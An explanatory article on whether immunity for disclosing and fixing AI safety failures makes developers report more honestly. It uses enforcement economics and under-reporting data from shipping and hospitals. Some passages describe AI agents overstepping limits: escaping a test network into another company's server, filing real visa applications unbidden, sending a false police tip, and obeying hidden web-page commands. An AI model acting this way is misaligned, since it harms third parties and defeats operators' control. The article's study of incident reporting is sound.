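# Whether legal immunity for corrected disclosures increases honest reporting of AI safety failures

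## What legal immunity for corrected disclosures means

A safe harbor is a rule that shields a party from stated legal consequences if it meets stated conditions. Copyright and securities law have contained such rules for decades. The rough idea for artificial intelligence is that a developer that reports its own failure and fixes it within a set time is promised that the report will not bring punishment. The report and fix together are called a corrected disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, describes a model in which the regulator reduces or waives the penalty if a company discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The model excludes certain serious or bad-faith cases.

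The hard case for immunity is a failure that the developer could probably keep secret. Suppose a developer finds in its test logs that its model broke out of the test network and entered another company's server. The other company has not noticed, and engineers can close the hole by the end of the week. Would a promise of immunity make the developer report the failure? US law often leaves that choice to the developer. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad legal requirement for AI developers to publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm.

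A developer might hesitate to report a failure candidly. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that such a report could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. These parties have different powers, and no single rule protects a developer from all of them. "Immunity" in this debate can mean any of four protections, and a developer that has one of them may still face considerable legal risk.

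### Four protections

Confidentiality limits who may learn the reporter's identity or the report's contents. It keeps journalists, competitors and customers from learning of the event through the report. The agency that receives the report can still act on it, and people can still learn of the event in other ways. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, in the text on the Cyber Policy Portal, provides this kind of confidentiality. It exempts cyber threat information that companies share with state or local governments from state open-records laws.

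Removing the name from a report may not keep the reporter anonymous. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, warns that a rare combination of categories in a database can alone identify the reporter. This problem is worse for AI than for most industries because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. An anonymous report about an unusual agent on an unusual task may therefore identify one of them.

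Use protection is a rule that a report cannot be used as evidence against the reporter, though the same facts may be proved by other means. In the example of the breached server, a regulator could not put the developer's report in front of a judge. It could still demand the server logs, question the engineers and ask the other company for its own records. The report also tells investigators where to look, which is a large part of its danger. (Some legal systems offer a stronger version that also excludes evidence investigators found by following the report. Ordinary use protection does not go that far.)

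The 2015 Act also provides a form of use protection by barring states from using the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activity, including through enforcement actions. The federal protection has a gap, because shared threat information may inform the development of regulations on cybersecurity threats, according to the text on govinfo. A company's report could therefore help produce a rule that later binds it, even if nobody fines the company over the event.

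Regulatory immunity is a promise by an agency or employer not to fine, discipline or prosecute over a reported event. It covers the event itself, not just the document, as use protection does. If the developer has regulatory immunity for the server breach, the agency can't penalize it for the breach even if other evidence proves it happened. But the promise binds only those who made it. Another agency, another state, a foreign government or the company whose server the model entered may still take action against the developer.

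That last risk is civil liability, meaning lawsuits by people who were harmed. Regulatory immunity leaves it in place, so a separate rule has to deal with it. Such rules vary widely in how much they cover. The US law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, also on govinfo, bars only lawsuits "solely based on the submission" of a report. A power company that reports a breach can't be sued for reporting it, but its customers can still sue over the breach. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a much broader protection, which it calls the "carrot", in which a company accepts outside audits and transparency disclosures in exchange for immunity from liability.

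The wide version of immunity takes away injured people's civil claims, whereas an agency that waives a fine gives up only its own power to penalize. Unless the legislature sets up another way to compensate injured people, they bear their losses themselves.

Lawmakers can grant these protections separately. The critical-infrastructure law, whose headings CustomsMobile lists, has one provision against the use of reported information in regulatory actions and another limiting lawsuits. Which protection matters most depends on what the reporter fears most. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. If courts become the main check on American developers, protection from regulatory action would remove the smaller threat.

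### The duty to correct

The fix is what separates a corrected disclosure from a confession. Typically the developer must report promptly, repair the fault by a deadline and show that the repair worked, and it loses the protection if it misses a step. (The phrase does not refer to a company amending an earlier false statement, which securities lawyers call a "corrective disclosure".)

Requiring a repair prevents a company from reporting the same fault every quarter and collecting immunity each time. It also gives the regulator something to check, since an inspector can test a repair even when nobody can establish whether the original account was complete. But the requirement makes reporting more burdensome, because a developer that might otherwise have settled for a quiet, partial fix now has to make a full one under supervision.

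What counts as a fix is less obvious for AI than for a faulty valve. If a test network had an open connection to the internet, engineers can close it. If the model tends to ignore limits that get in the way of its task, there may be no known repair, and the developer can only contain the model better, retrain and retest it, or withdraw it. A deadline that gives engineers enough time to close the connection may be impossible to meet when the problem is the model's behavior. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary US government guide from NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that developers verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work.

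Policy proposals do not always make legal protection conditional on fixing the failure. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends trying out safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports. It separately recommends that developers plan how to fix failures and that someone follow up, so a developer could have to make the repair whether or not it had received any protection. In either design, repairing the fault does not compensate the victim, so the developer in the example can close the hole in its test network and still owe the other company for the damage.

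### Who is reporting, and to whom

A nurse who tells the hospital about a wrong dose has different fears from a hospital that tells a regulator about a run of wrong doses. The nurse worries about discipline, dismissal and the opinion of colleagues, and the hospital can remove at least the first two worries by promising not to punish. The hospital worries about fines, lawsuits and lost patients. It decides slowly whether to report, on legal advice, and its employees may never learn what it decided.

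In an AI company, the two decisions come one after the other. An engineer who notices something odd decides whether to tell a manager, and the company then decides whether to tell the government. Reports can be lost at either step, so if engineers pass on half of what they notice and the company passes on half of what they report, the government learns of a quarter. Immunity for the company affects only the second step, unless the company extends a similar promise to its staff. Protection for engineers brings more reports to the company but does not oblige it to pass them to the government.

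Whistleblower protection, by contrast, covers employees who bypass their employer to report a problem. California and EU rules for advanced AI include both incident reporting by companies and whistleblower protection for staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The two can reinforce each other, since a company has less reason to stay silent about an incident when any of its engineers could safely report it.

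Who receives the protection matters when people apply lessons from other industries. European aviation law combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the reporter and mandatory removal of identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites it as showing that a duty to report and non-punitive treatment are compatible, and suggests something similar for the EU's AI Act. The example does support compatibility, but aviation's non-punitive treatment mainly protects individuals, such as pilots and mechanics, while the AI Act puts the reporting duty on the provider, which is usually a company. We therefore can't assume that protections that reassure pilots will also reassure a company's lawyers.

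"Safe harbor" has another common meaning in AI policy. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses the term for the legal protection of outside researchers who probe a product in good faith and report what they find. A corrected disclosure concerns the discloser's own failure rather than someone else's.

### Three kinds of AI failure

Misuse is harmful use of an AI system by a person, such as a hacker using a model to break into a network and steal data. The FBI warned about this kind of hacking in December 2026, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026). The developer did not carry out the attack, but it might have to admit in a report that its safeguards failed to stop the hacker.

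A control failure occurs when an AI system, without being instructed to, takes a significant action that breaks the limits its operator set. Hoefer describes one at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. During a test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications without being told to.

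An evaluation surprise is a test result showing a dangerous capability or behaviour that the developer did not expect. Suppose a developer asks a new model to plan an attack on a simulated power grid, expecting it to fail, and the plan works. Nobody has been harmed, and the only evidence is a file that belongs to the developer.

NIST, NSA and CISA count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a stranger hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat that as the primary cause of a control failure; it is closer to misuse. A test can still produce a control failure. The visa applications came out of a test, but they were a control failure and more than a surprising result because the model acted on a live government website.

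A near miss, which railways call a close call, is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an AI agent might find a password to a live system but run out of time before using it. The agencies' definition for AI is based on the risk of a control failure rather than the risk of harm, so if an agent breaks out of its limits and hurts nobody, that is already a full incident. A hospital might file the equivalent event as a near miss, which matters when comparing AI reports with hospital reports.

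### More reports and more honest reports

A safe harbor might increase the number of reports without making them more honest. The reporting rate is the number of reports per unit of activity, such as per 1,000 patient days in a hospital. The capture rate is the share of actual events that the reporting system recorded. Candor is how complete, accurate and prompt a report is, including whether it discloses facts that reflect badly on the reporter.

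A developer's reporting rate can rise without any change in its capture rate, the share of failures it reports. For example, a hypothetical developer runs a million agent sessions a month, has 50 control failures and reports 5. Its reporting rate is 5 per million sessions and its capture rate is 10%. Regulators then offer immunity, and the next year the developer reports 15 failures a month. If there are still 50 failures a month, the capture rate has tripled to 30% and the policy appears to have worked. If newer models fail three times as often, there are now 150 failures a month, the capture rate is still 10%, and the developer is no more forthcoming than before. An outsider who sees only the 15 reports cannot tell which happened.

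Immunity could increase the number of reports without making them more candid. "An agent accessed an external resource during testing; the issue is resolved" counts as one report, and so does a ten-page account in which the company identifies the misconfigured server and admits that an engineer had raised the problem a month earlier. A company that wants protection at the lowest risk will be tempted to file many short, vague reports. Limiting immunity to what each report describes would encourage more detail, because a vague report would then protect the company from very little.

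How promptly a company reports a failure depends partly on when it detects the failure, which immunity does not directly affect. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. By Hoefer's account, the company detected it in late September and the police found out in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time had passed before Anthropic knew. A promise of immunity could have shortened only the time between detection and disclosure, unless it also gave the company a reason to look harder for failures.

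### Why 2026, and why hospitals, ships and trains

The question became pressing in 2026 because AI agents broke into outside companies' systems and, as GovAI noted, the public learned of it from researchers, government evaluators, the companies involved and their victims. Existing reporting rules had not reliably brought such events to light. In December, the White House told regulators to encourage voluntary sharing of cybersecurity information, but its memo was about cyber threats rather than AI failures as such (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

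AI has almost no track record from which to judge whether this kind of immunity works, but hospitals, shipping and rail have run reporting systems under different mixes of confidentiality, immunity and legal duty, in some cases for decades. Some introduced a protection at a known date, so researchers can compare reporting before and after. Sometimes they can also check reports against an independent count, for example by reading patients' charts to see how many of the errors in them were reported. An important difference from AI is that many of the reporters in these systems are nurses, seafarers and train crews describing their own work, whereas an AI developer is a company deciding whether to tell the state.

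## When reporting a failure costs less than hiding it

A company deciding whether to report a failure compares two costs. If it reports, it faces the regulator's sanction, lawsuits, lost reputation and the cost of correcting the fault. If it stays silent, it faces those costs only if someone else discovers the failure, but it may then also face a penalty for concealment. A company that cares only about cost will report when

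sanction + lawsuits + reputation + correction ≤ chance of discovery × (sanction + lawsuits + reputation + correction + concealment penalty)

Suppose the developer whose model broke into another company's server expects a sanction of 10, lawsuits of 20, a loss of reputation of 15 and a correction cost of 5. (The figures are invented, and only their proportions matter.) Reporting costs a total of 50. Without a concealment penalty, the expected cost of silence is 50 multiplied by the chance of discovery, so silence costs less unless discovery is certain.

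Regulatory immunity spares a developer the sanction only if it reports the failure. The developer now loses 40 by reporting and still loses 50 if it hides the failure and is discovered, so reporting is worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 80%. The immunity doesn't change the decision of a developer that puts its chance of discovery at 30%.

A concealment penalty of 30 raises the cost of discovery after silence to 80. Reporting then costs no more than silence once the chance of discovery reaches 62.5% without immunity (50 divided by 80), or 50% with it. In this example, the penalty lowers the threshold for reporting more than immunity does. But the penalty has little effect when discovery is unlikely. If the chance is 10%, the penalty would have to be 450, nine times all the other costs together, to make an unprotected developer report.

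### Adding confidentiality and civil protection

The sanction is only a fifth of what the developer in the example stands to lose by reporting. The table adds confidentiality and civil protection. In this example, confidentiality prevents all of the reputational loss, and civil protection prevents the lawsuits.

| Protection for a developer that reports | Cost of reporting | Reporting pays from this chance of discovery | The same, with a concealment penalty of 30 |
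|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100% | 62.5% |
| Regulatory immunity | 40 | 80% | 50% |
| Regulatory immunity and confidentiality | 25 | 50% | 31% |
| Regulatory immunity and civil protection | 20 | 40% | 25% |
| All three | 5 | 10% | 6% |

Civil protection lowers the threshold most because lawsuits are the largest cost in the example. Confidentiality might matter more for a well-known developer with few possible plaintiffs. The confidentiality rows also assume the best case, since readers may be able to guess which company an anonymous report came from. If confidentiality saved only 5 of the 15, immunity and confidentiality together would lower the threshold to 70% rather than 50%. But confidentiality can also prevent lawsuits, because people who never hear of a failure can't sue over it. This makes it more attractive to the developer at the expense of the people harmed.

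Use protection is worth less than regulatory immunity. If the regulator could prove the breach from other evidence half the time, a developer that reports would still face an expected sanction of 5, and the threshold would be 90%.

The inequality assumes that a silent developer avoids the cost of correction unless someone discovers the failure. But the developer might fix the problem without reporting it. It would then pay the 5 whether or not it reported the failure, and the thresholds with regulatory immunity would fall slightly, to 78% without the concealment penalty and 47% with it.

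Companies do seem to weigh the chance of being caught when they decide whether to report. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, said in a 2013 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter (*NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*) that outside lawyers often advise firms not to report because the government is unlikely to detect the offence. Nobody knows precisely how likely AI failures are to be discovered, but the chance is probably much higher for a break-in that the victim can see than for a test result in a private file.

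### Why reporters pay something in the economic theory

Economists usually recommend a smaller penalty, rather than immunity, for people who report their own violations. The standard model comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). In it, an authority examines people at random and fines those who have committed a harmful act. Anyone who confesses before an examination pays a smaller, certain fine instead. People confess if the certain fine is no larger than the full fine multiplied by the chance of detection.

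Suppose the full fine for dumping waste is 100 and inspectors detect 20% of the firms that dump. A firm that dumps and stays silent expects to pay 20, so the authority offers to charge firms 20 if they report themselves. Firms still dump only if it saves them more than 20, so deterrence is unchanged. But the firms that dump now report it, and the authority no longer has to spend money examining them. Firms that dislike risk also gain by swapping an uncertain fine for a certain one.

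If firms that reported paid nothing, the firm that would save 10 by dumping its waste would dump it, report it and keep the 10. So in this model the right discount is 80%, and full immunity is too generous. The discount should shrink as detection becomes more likely. Kaplow and Shavell infer that a person who confesses when the police have little evidence should get a large reduction, and one who confesses after the police have built a case should get a small one.

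In *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993), Arun Malik independently reached a similar result for pollution that depends partly on chance. Kaplow and Shavell's argument also covers accidents. A firm can take precautions against a spill and report any that still happens, and the expected fine then affects how careful the firm is.

The savings can disappear if reports are expensive to process, because the authority has to handle every report, whereas without self-reporting it would pursue only the cases it detected. If the chance of detection is 20%, Kaplow and Shavell's formula gives a net saving only when an examination costs more than four times as much as handling a report and collecting the payment. That condition would probably hold for serious AI failures, since examining a developer's systems takes scarce expertise, but perhaps not for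 thousands of trivial ones.

In the model, a company also can't exempt itself from inspection by admitting a small failure to distract from a large one. When there are several kinds of harmful act, the authority examines people most often if they report nothing and somewhat less often if they admit a minor act. It leaves people alone only if they admit the worst acts.

The theory fits AI developers imperfectly because Kaplow and Shavell's authority controls everything the reporter pays, while an AI developer's regulator controls only the sanction of 10. If the chance of discovery is 20% and there is no concealment penalty, silence has an expected cost of 10. Reporting costs the developer 40 in lawsuits, reputational damage and correction, so even if the regulator waives the whole sanction, reporting costs 30 more than silence. A regulator that can't reduce those other costs would need a concealment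 penalty of 150 to close the gap, and the discount that Kaplow and Shavell recommend would not be enough.

Kaplow and Shavell also assume that people know what they have done and how likely they are to be caught. They concede that many offenders don't report in practice. They suggest this is because discounts are often too small, some people underestimate the risk or don't realise they have broken a rule, and others know their case is unusually hard to detect.

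The chance of detection can also fall once a regulator relies on reports. Arlen warned in the interview that prosecutors who let companies do most of the investigating might spend too little on their own investigations, which would give firms less reason to report. The regulator therefore can't spend elsewhere all the money it saves on examining firms that report.

### The value of an early fix

Kaplow and Shavell's main model includes the money that reporting saves but not the harm that early repair prevents. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) adds the benefit of preventing that harm. Firms that don't report clean up only when the authority catches them, but a reporting scheme can get every reporting firm to clean up.

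Suppose 100 firms each have a leak that costs 5 to repair and does 40 of damage if left alone. If inspectors catch 20 firms, the other 80 leaks continue, and society loses a net 35 on each, or 2,800 in total. A scheme that led all 100 firms to report would prevent that loss, even if it raised no more in fines.

This is the best economic argument for tying protection to correction. It is strongest when the harm continues until someone acts and the company would not act on its own. If a developer would close the hole in its test network by the end of the week anyway, society gets most of that benefit without a report. A report would still let the other company check its server for damage and let other developers look for the same hole.

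### Full immunity and care beforehand

A company that expects to lose little from a failure has less reason to prevent it. In the developer's original figures, the concealment penalty is 30 and the chance of discovery is 60%. Without protection, the developer hides a breakout and expects to lose 48. With regulatory immunity, it reports the breakout and loses 40, and with all three protections that loss falls to 5.

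Before the test, the developer could have spent 12 to isolate its network, cutting the chance of a breakout from 50% to 10%. This would save the developer an expected 19.2 without protection and 16 with regulatory immunity, so it would take the precaution in both cases. With all three protections, the expected saving is only 2, so it would not. The combination of protections that best encourages reporting therefore also leads to more failures.

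Arlen objects to full immunity for a related reason. If a firm could report, cooperate and owe nothing, she said in the interview, it could pay staff in ways that encourage crime, report the crimes and keep the profits. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Arlen and Kraakman recommend a high penalty that falls for firms that monitor their staff and report what they find. Even a firm that did both would owe the harm divided by the chance of detection, so if the harm were 20 and the chance of detection 50%, it would owe 40. They want this remaining liability so that firms have a reason to prevent misconduct and to avoid activities whose full cost exceeds their value.

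Regulatory immunity might not make AI developers much less careful, because lawsuits and lost reputation would still make failures expensive. These can serve as Arlen and Kraakman's remaining liability, but only if somebody was harmed, learns of it and can prove it in court. A law that combined regulatory immunity with strict confidentiality would make it much harder for people to learn that they had been harmed.

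Regulators can reward disclosure with something less than immunity, such as fewer future inspections. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, modelled this for environmental violations and found that firms audit more and disclose and repair more of their accidental violations. Deliberate violations could rise or fall. Stafford found that, under reasonable assumptions, firms can use self-policing as a substitute for deliberate compliance, which could leave the environment worse off.

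### The incentive not to look

This section has so far assumed that the developer knows about its failure. In practice, a developer often has to search for failures, and what it finds can be used against it. The Coors Brewing Company reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, the state sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's disclosure, although it would never have known of the violations otherwise.

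Bigger fines may not stop firms from hiding failures. Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that making a firm liable for every offence by its staff can discourage it from monitoring them. Monitoring deters some offences, but it also makes the government more likely to learn of those it doesn't deter.

In a numerical example from Arlen and Kraakman, employees commit five offences if the firm doesn't monitor them, and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, employees commit only three offences, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring prevents two offences but leaves the firm worse off, even before counting the cost of monitoring. Doubling the fine doubles the gap in expected fines. Hamdani and Klement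 likewise argue that harsh penalties on professional firms can discourage them from monitoring for misconduct.

Pfaff and Sanchirico study a firm that doesn't know what harm it is causing, which makes it more like an AI developer with unread test logs. Suppose the harm is 30 and would cost 20 to fix. The regulator has a 30% chance of detecting it if the firm has investigated, because investigations leave documents, and a 15% chance if it hasn't. A fine of 100 gives a firm that knows of the harm the right incentive, because its expected fine of 30 equals the harm and is more than the 20 it would spend on the fix. But a firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only 15. It has no reason to pay for an investigation, because if it found the harm, it would then have to spend at least 20 on the fix.

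A reporting duty that begins when the developer learns of a failure can make ignorance even more attractive. Suppose a breakout has happened and the developer hasn't read the logs. If it never reads them, outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering the breakout, and the developer expects to lose 15. It faces no concealment penalty because it didn't hide anything it knew. If it reads the logs, there is a written record, the chance of discovery rises to 50%, and the concealment penalty of 30 applies. The developer then expects to lose 40 whether it stays silent or reports under regulatory immunity. Reading the logs therefore raises its expected loss by 25, partly because of the same penalty that encouraged informed developers to report.

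Immunity can fix this only by greatly lowering the cost of reporting. In the example, that cost has to fall below 15, which takes all three protections, but those same protections made the developer careless about isolating its network.

### Charging more for ignorance

The alternative is to fine firms more heavily if they didn't investigate, which is Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic solution. In their setting, with a harm of 30, the fine would be 100 for a firm that investigated and 200 for one that didn't. Both firms then expect to pay 30, so investigating no longer raises the expected fine. They offer this as a reply to the legal scholar David Dana, who argued in 1996 that immunity for environmental audits weakens the incentive to prevent violations. A higher fine for firms that didn't investigate encourages investigation without weakening that incentive.

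In the logs example, an additional penalty of about 83 for not reading the logs would make that choice cost the developer as much as reading them and reporting under regulatory immunity. The developer would still lose 40 from a breakout, so it would have reason to isolate its network.

The difficulty is that regulators usually can't see how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three indirect signs:

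- **How the regulator found the violation.** Internal documents suggest that the firm investigated, so the fine should be lower if the regulator found the violation through them. In their example, documents turn up in 70% of detected cases when the firm investigated and in 20% when it didn't. A fine of one and a third times the harm with documents, and eight times the harm without them, makes both kinds of firm expect to pay exactly the harm. (The article prints "one-third" for the lower fine, but the sums need one and a third.)
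- **Whether the firm disclosed it.** A firm that discloses pays the harm of 30 for certain, and one that the regulator catches pays 200. A firm that has investigated would expect to pay 60 by hiding the result, so it discloses.
- **Whether the firm would have fixed it.** The regulator adds a fine for harms so cheap to repair that any firm that knew of them would have repaired them. An open internet connection on a test network might be an example.

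The second sign is closest to a safe harbor for corrected disclosures, but the reporter still pays for the harm, and Pfaff and Sanchirico don't require the violation to be corrected. They also doubt that disclosures would be truthful. A firm might report its milder violations to draw attention away from serious ones, or invent moderate violations without having investigated. Continuing to examine people who admit minor acts, as in Kaplow and Shavell, would reduce that temptation but use up some of the expected savings from self-reporting.

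Arlen and Kraakman would impose a direct duty to monitor. In a simple version, a firm that monitors properly escapes liability for what it finds, so monitoring can't increase its expected fines. If the fine is twice the cost of monitoring, the firm in their example monitors, because it expects to pay one unit if it does and two if it doesn't. Courts would have to know what proper monitoring is. Arlen, who opposes letting firms off merely because they have a compliance program, said in the interview that effective programs are all too easy to fake.

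Courts would find AI testing particularly hard to judge because good practice changes with each generation of models. Arlen and Kraakman answer this kind of objection by arguing that even a badly specified duty will produce some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none. A regulator could at least start with things an inspector can verify, such as whether the developer kept its agents' logs and whether anyone read them.

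## How under-reporting and candor are measured

A developer may file more reports because it has had more failures or has become more willing to report them. Its engineers may also have started reading logs that nobody used to open, or the company may have begun filing trivial reports or splitting one failure across several reports. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the number of reports isn't enough to tell them apart.

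Hospitals have the same difficulty. In a review by the US health department's watchdog, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2012), 10 of 34 hospital administrators said their reporting data could be hard to interpret. A rise in one type of report might mean more events or better reporting. A new form can also raise the count. *Marine traffic, accidents, and underreporting in the Baltic Sea* (Sormunen, Hänninen and Kujala, 2016) says that HELCOM, the Baltic Sea's environmental commission, suspected a new reporting format had increased the number of accident reports from 2004.

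Dividing reports by activity helps only if the measure of activity is sound. Sormunen and colleagues report that ships entered and left the Gulf of Finland 8% more often in 2011 than in 2007, but port visits inside the gulf fell by about a quarter. If the number of accident reports had stayed constant, the reporting rate would have fallen when measured per entry or exit and risen when measured per port visit. AI developers would have to choose whether to measure activity in agent sessions, actions or hours.

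### Comparing two lists of accidents

To calculate a capture rate, researchers need to estimate how many events really happened. One method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count wild animals. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has tags. For accidents, researchers use two databases instead of two catches.

Suppose database A holds 60 accidents, database B holds 50, and 30 accidents are in both. A has therefore caught 30 of B's 50 accidents, or 60%. If A catches 60% of all accidents, its 60 records imply that about 100 happened. In general:

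estimated total = (accidents in A × accidents in B) ÷ accidents in both

The databases together hold 80 different accidents (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 are in neither.

Researchers must match the records correctly. If they overlooked 5 of the 30 shared accidents, the estimate would rise from 100 to 120. The databases must also cover the same kinds of accident, because records that could never match would inflate the estimate too.

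The formula also assumes that an accident in A is no more likely than any other to be in B. In practice it often is, because both databases draw on the same news reports or the same officials. Suppose 100 accidents happened but shared sources raise the overlap from 30 to 40. The formula then gives 75 (60 × 50 ÷ 40). Since the databases hold 70 different accidents, the researchers would think they were missing 5 when they were missing 30. Databases with no shared sources can produce the same error if both are more likely to include serious accidents than minor ones.

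This could make a safe harbor look effective when it isn't. If a new law led two agencies to rely on the same tips, and the overlap rose from 30 to 40 as a result, A's apparent capture rate would rise from 60% to 80% with no additional reports.

The statistician Anne Chao devised a formula that is less sensitive to shared sources:

estimated total = different accidents on record + (accidents in only one database)² ÷ (4 × accidents in both)

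It gives about 101 in the original example but only 76 when the overlap is 40. It raises the estimate much more when one database is far larger than the other.

### How much shipping databases miss

Hassel, Asbjornslett and Hole (2011), in *Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases*, compared the records of several national maritime authorities with those of IHS Fairplay, a commercial database, for 2005 to 2009. They estimated that the authorities held at most 14% to 74% of the accidents to ships under their flags, while IHS Fairplay held 4% to 62%. Hassel (2010), a master's thesis with the same title, gives the counts for each flag. It covers commercial ships over 100 gross tons, and Hassel matched the records by hand. Four of the flags show how much the results vary:

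| Flag | Authority's records | IHS Fairplay's records | In both | Estimated total, basic formula | Estimated total, Chao's formula | Share the authority held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 596 | 529 | 203 | 1,553 | 1,559 | 38% |
| United Kingdom | 1,428 | 401 | 229 | 2,501 | 3,652 | 39% to 57% |
| Canada | 722 | 608 | 454 | 967 | 974 | 74% to 75% |
| United States | 2,362 | 632 | 135 | 11,058 | 16,600 | 14% to 21% |

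The American estimate is the weakest. The US Coast Guard sent Hassel data only on collisions and groundings, but IHS Fairplay also records fires and machinery damage. The fire and machinery records therefore had no possible match in the Coast Guard data, so the estimated total is probably too high and the 14% at the bottom of the published range too low. Hassel put most weight on the estimates for Norway, the United Kingdom and Canada.

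Hassel and colleagues estimate that about half of all accidents go unreported. Judging by the thesis, "unreported" means missing from both databases, so a single authority can miss more. For Norway, an estimated 41% of accidents were missing from both databases, and 62% were missing from the authority's own. Part of this gap can be counted directly. Together, the two databases held 922 different accidents to Norwegian ships, and the authority had only 65% of them.

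Shipowners have a financial reason to tell their insurers about accidents, so Hassel also estimated accident numbers by scaling up claims made to Nordic insurers to match the size of each fleet. This gave 2,579 accidents for Norway, far more than either formula did. It gave fewer accidents for the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada than the databases already held, and Hassel treated the method only as a rough indicator.

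An earlier comparison of Norwegian-registered tankers, from February 1997 to February 2007, produced similar results. *Reporting of Accidents and Incidents* (ICS, IACS, OCIMF, INTERTANKO, P&I Clubs, SIGTTO and INTERCARGO, 2014), a paper from shipping industry bodies to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), puts the Norwegian authority's share at no more than 41% and that of Lloyd's Register Fairplay (later IHS Fairplay) at no more than 30%. These are upper bounds because shared sources make the estimated total too low, which makes the shares too high.

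Sormunen and colleagues' estimate for the Baltic rests on much less data. They compared HELCOM's records with Finland's own accident database for January 2004 to June 2006. HELCOM's records listed 28 accidents, the Finnish database listed 47, and 23 were in both, which implies about 57 in total, or 61 by Chao's formula. The abstract puts under-reporting at 40% to 50%, but the detailed results show that HELCOM's records included only 46% to 49% of accidents, so slightly more than half were missing. The true share missing is probably higher still, because the Finnish authorities supplied both databases. Sormunen and colleagues nevertheless suggest at least doubling HELCOM's figures for the whole Baltic.

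Dugan and Utne took a simpler approach. Dugan and Utne (2023), in *Evaluating differences between maritime accident databases*, took 6,620 US Coast Guard records from 2014 to 2021 and checked how many were also in two other databases. IHS Fairplay had 4.9% of them and the IMO's own database 0.4%. IHS Fairplay had 35.7% of the serious accidents but only 2.9% of the others. These percentages are not capture rates in the strict sense, because the Coast Guard also lacked some accidents that the other databases held. The difference by severity is still large enough to cast doubt on capture-recapture estimates that pool serious and minor accidents. (Sormunen and colleagues cite the Norwegian tanker study as finding no significant effect of severity, so this may vary between fleets.)

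Comparing databases doesn't show why a report is missing. Hassel mentions oversights, crews who don't know the procedure, and companies that worry about their reputation or delays to their ships. Immunity would do nothing about oversights or crews' ignorance of the procedure, and it might not do much about the companies' worries.

### Searching patients' charts

Hospital staff keep a chart for every patient, whether or not anyone files an incident report. For its 2012 review, the HHS Office of Inspector General randomly sampled 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses screened the charts for signs of harm, and coders looked for diagnoses that were absent on admission. Physicians then reviewed the 420 cases flagged by these checks or by a return to hospital within 30 days, and identified 302 harm events. The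 office asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had captured each event, and received answers about 293.

The hospitals had captured 40 of them, or an estimated 14% (margin of error 10% to 18%). Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. They had reported all five falls with injury but none of the 24 cases of patients receiving too much intravenous fluid. Hospitals often train staff to report falls, and a fall happens at one obvious moment.

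The office asked administrators, not the staff involved, why events had gone unreported. For 62% of all events, administrators thought staff had not recognized anything to report, often because there was no obvious error or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% went unreported even though staff usually reported events of that type. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report the event. If staff had reported all of that 25%, the capture rate would have been 38%. If the administrators were right, that is roughly the most that greater willingness alone could have achieved. They did not list fear of punishment as a reason, but they may not have known about it or wanted to mention it.

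The 14% may be too low. Hospitals answered about two years after the events, and the office acknowledged that some might have withheld reports for fear of liability. That fear can therefore distort measurements of under-reporting as well as the reporting itself.

The office repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of those events, according to Advisory Board (2025). The hospitals had missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, so the confirmed capture rate is 35%.

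The reasons events went unreported had changed little. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's disease, and filing a report wasn't standard practice for 16%.

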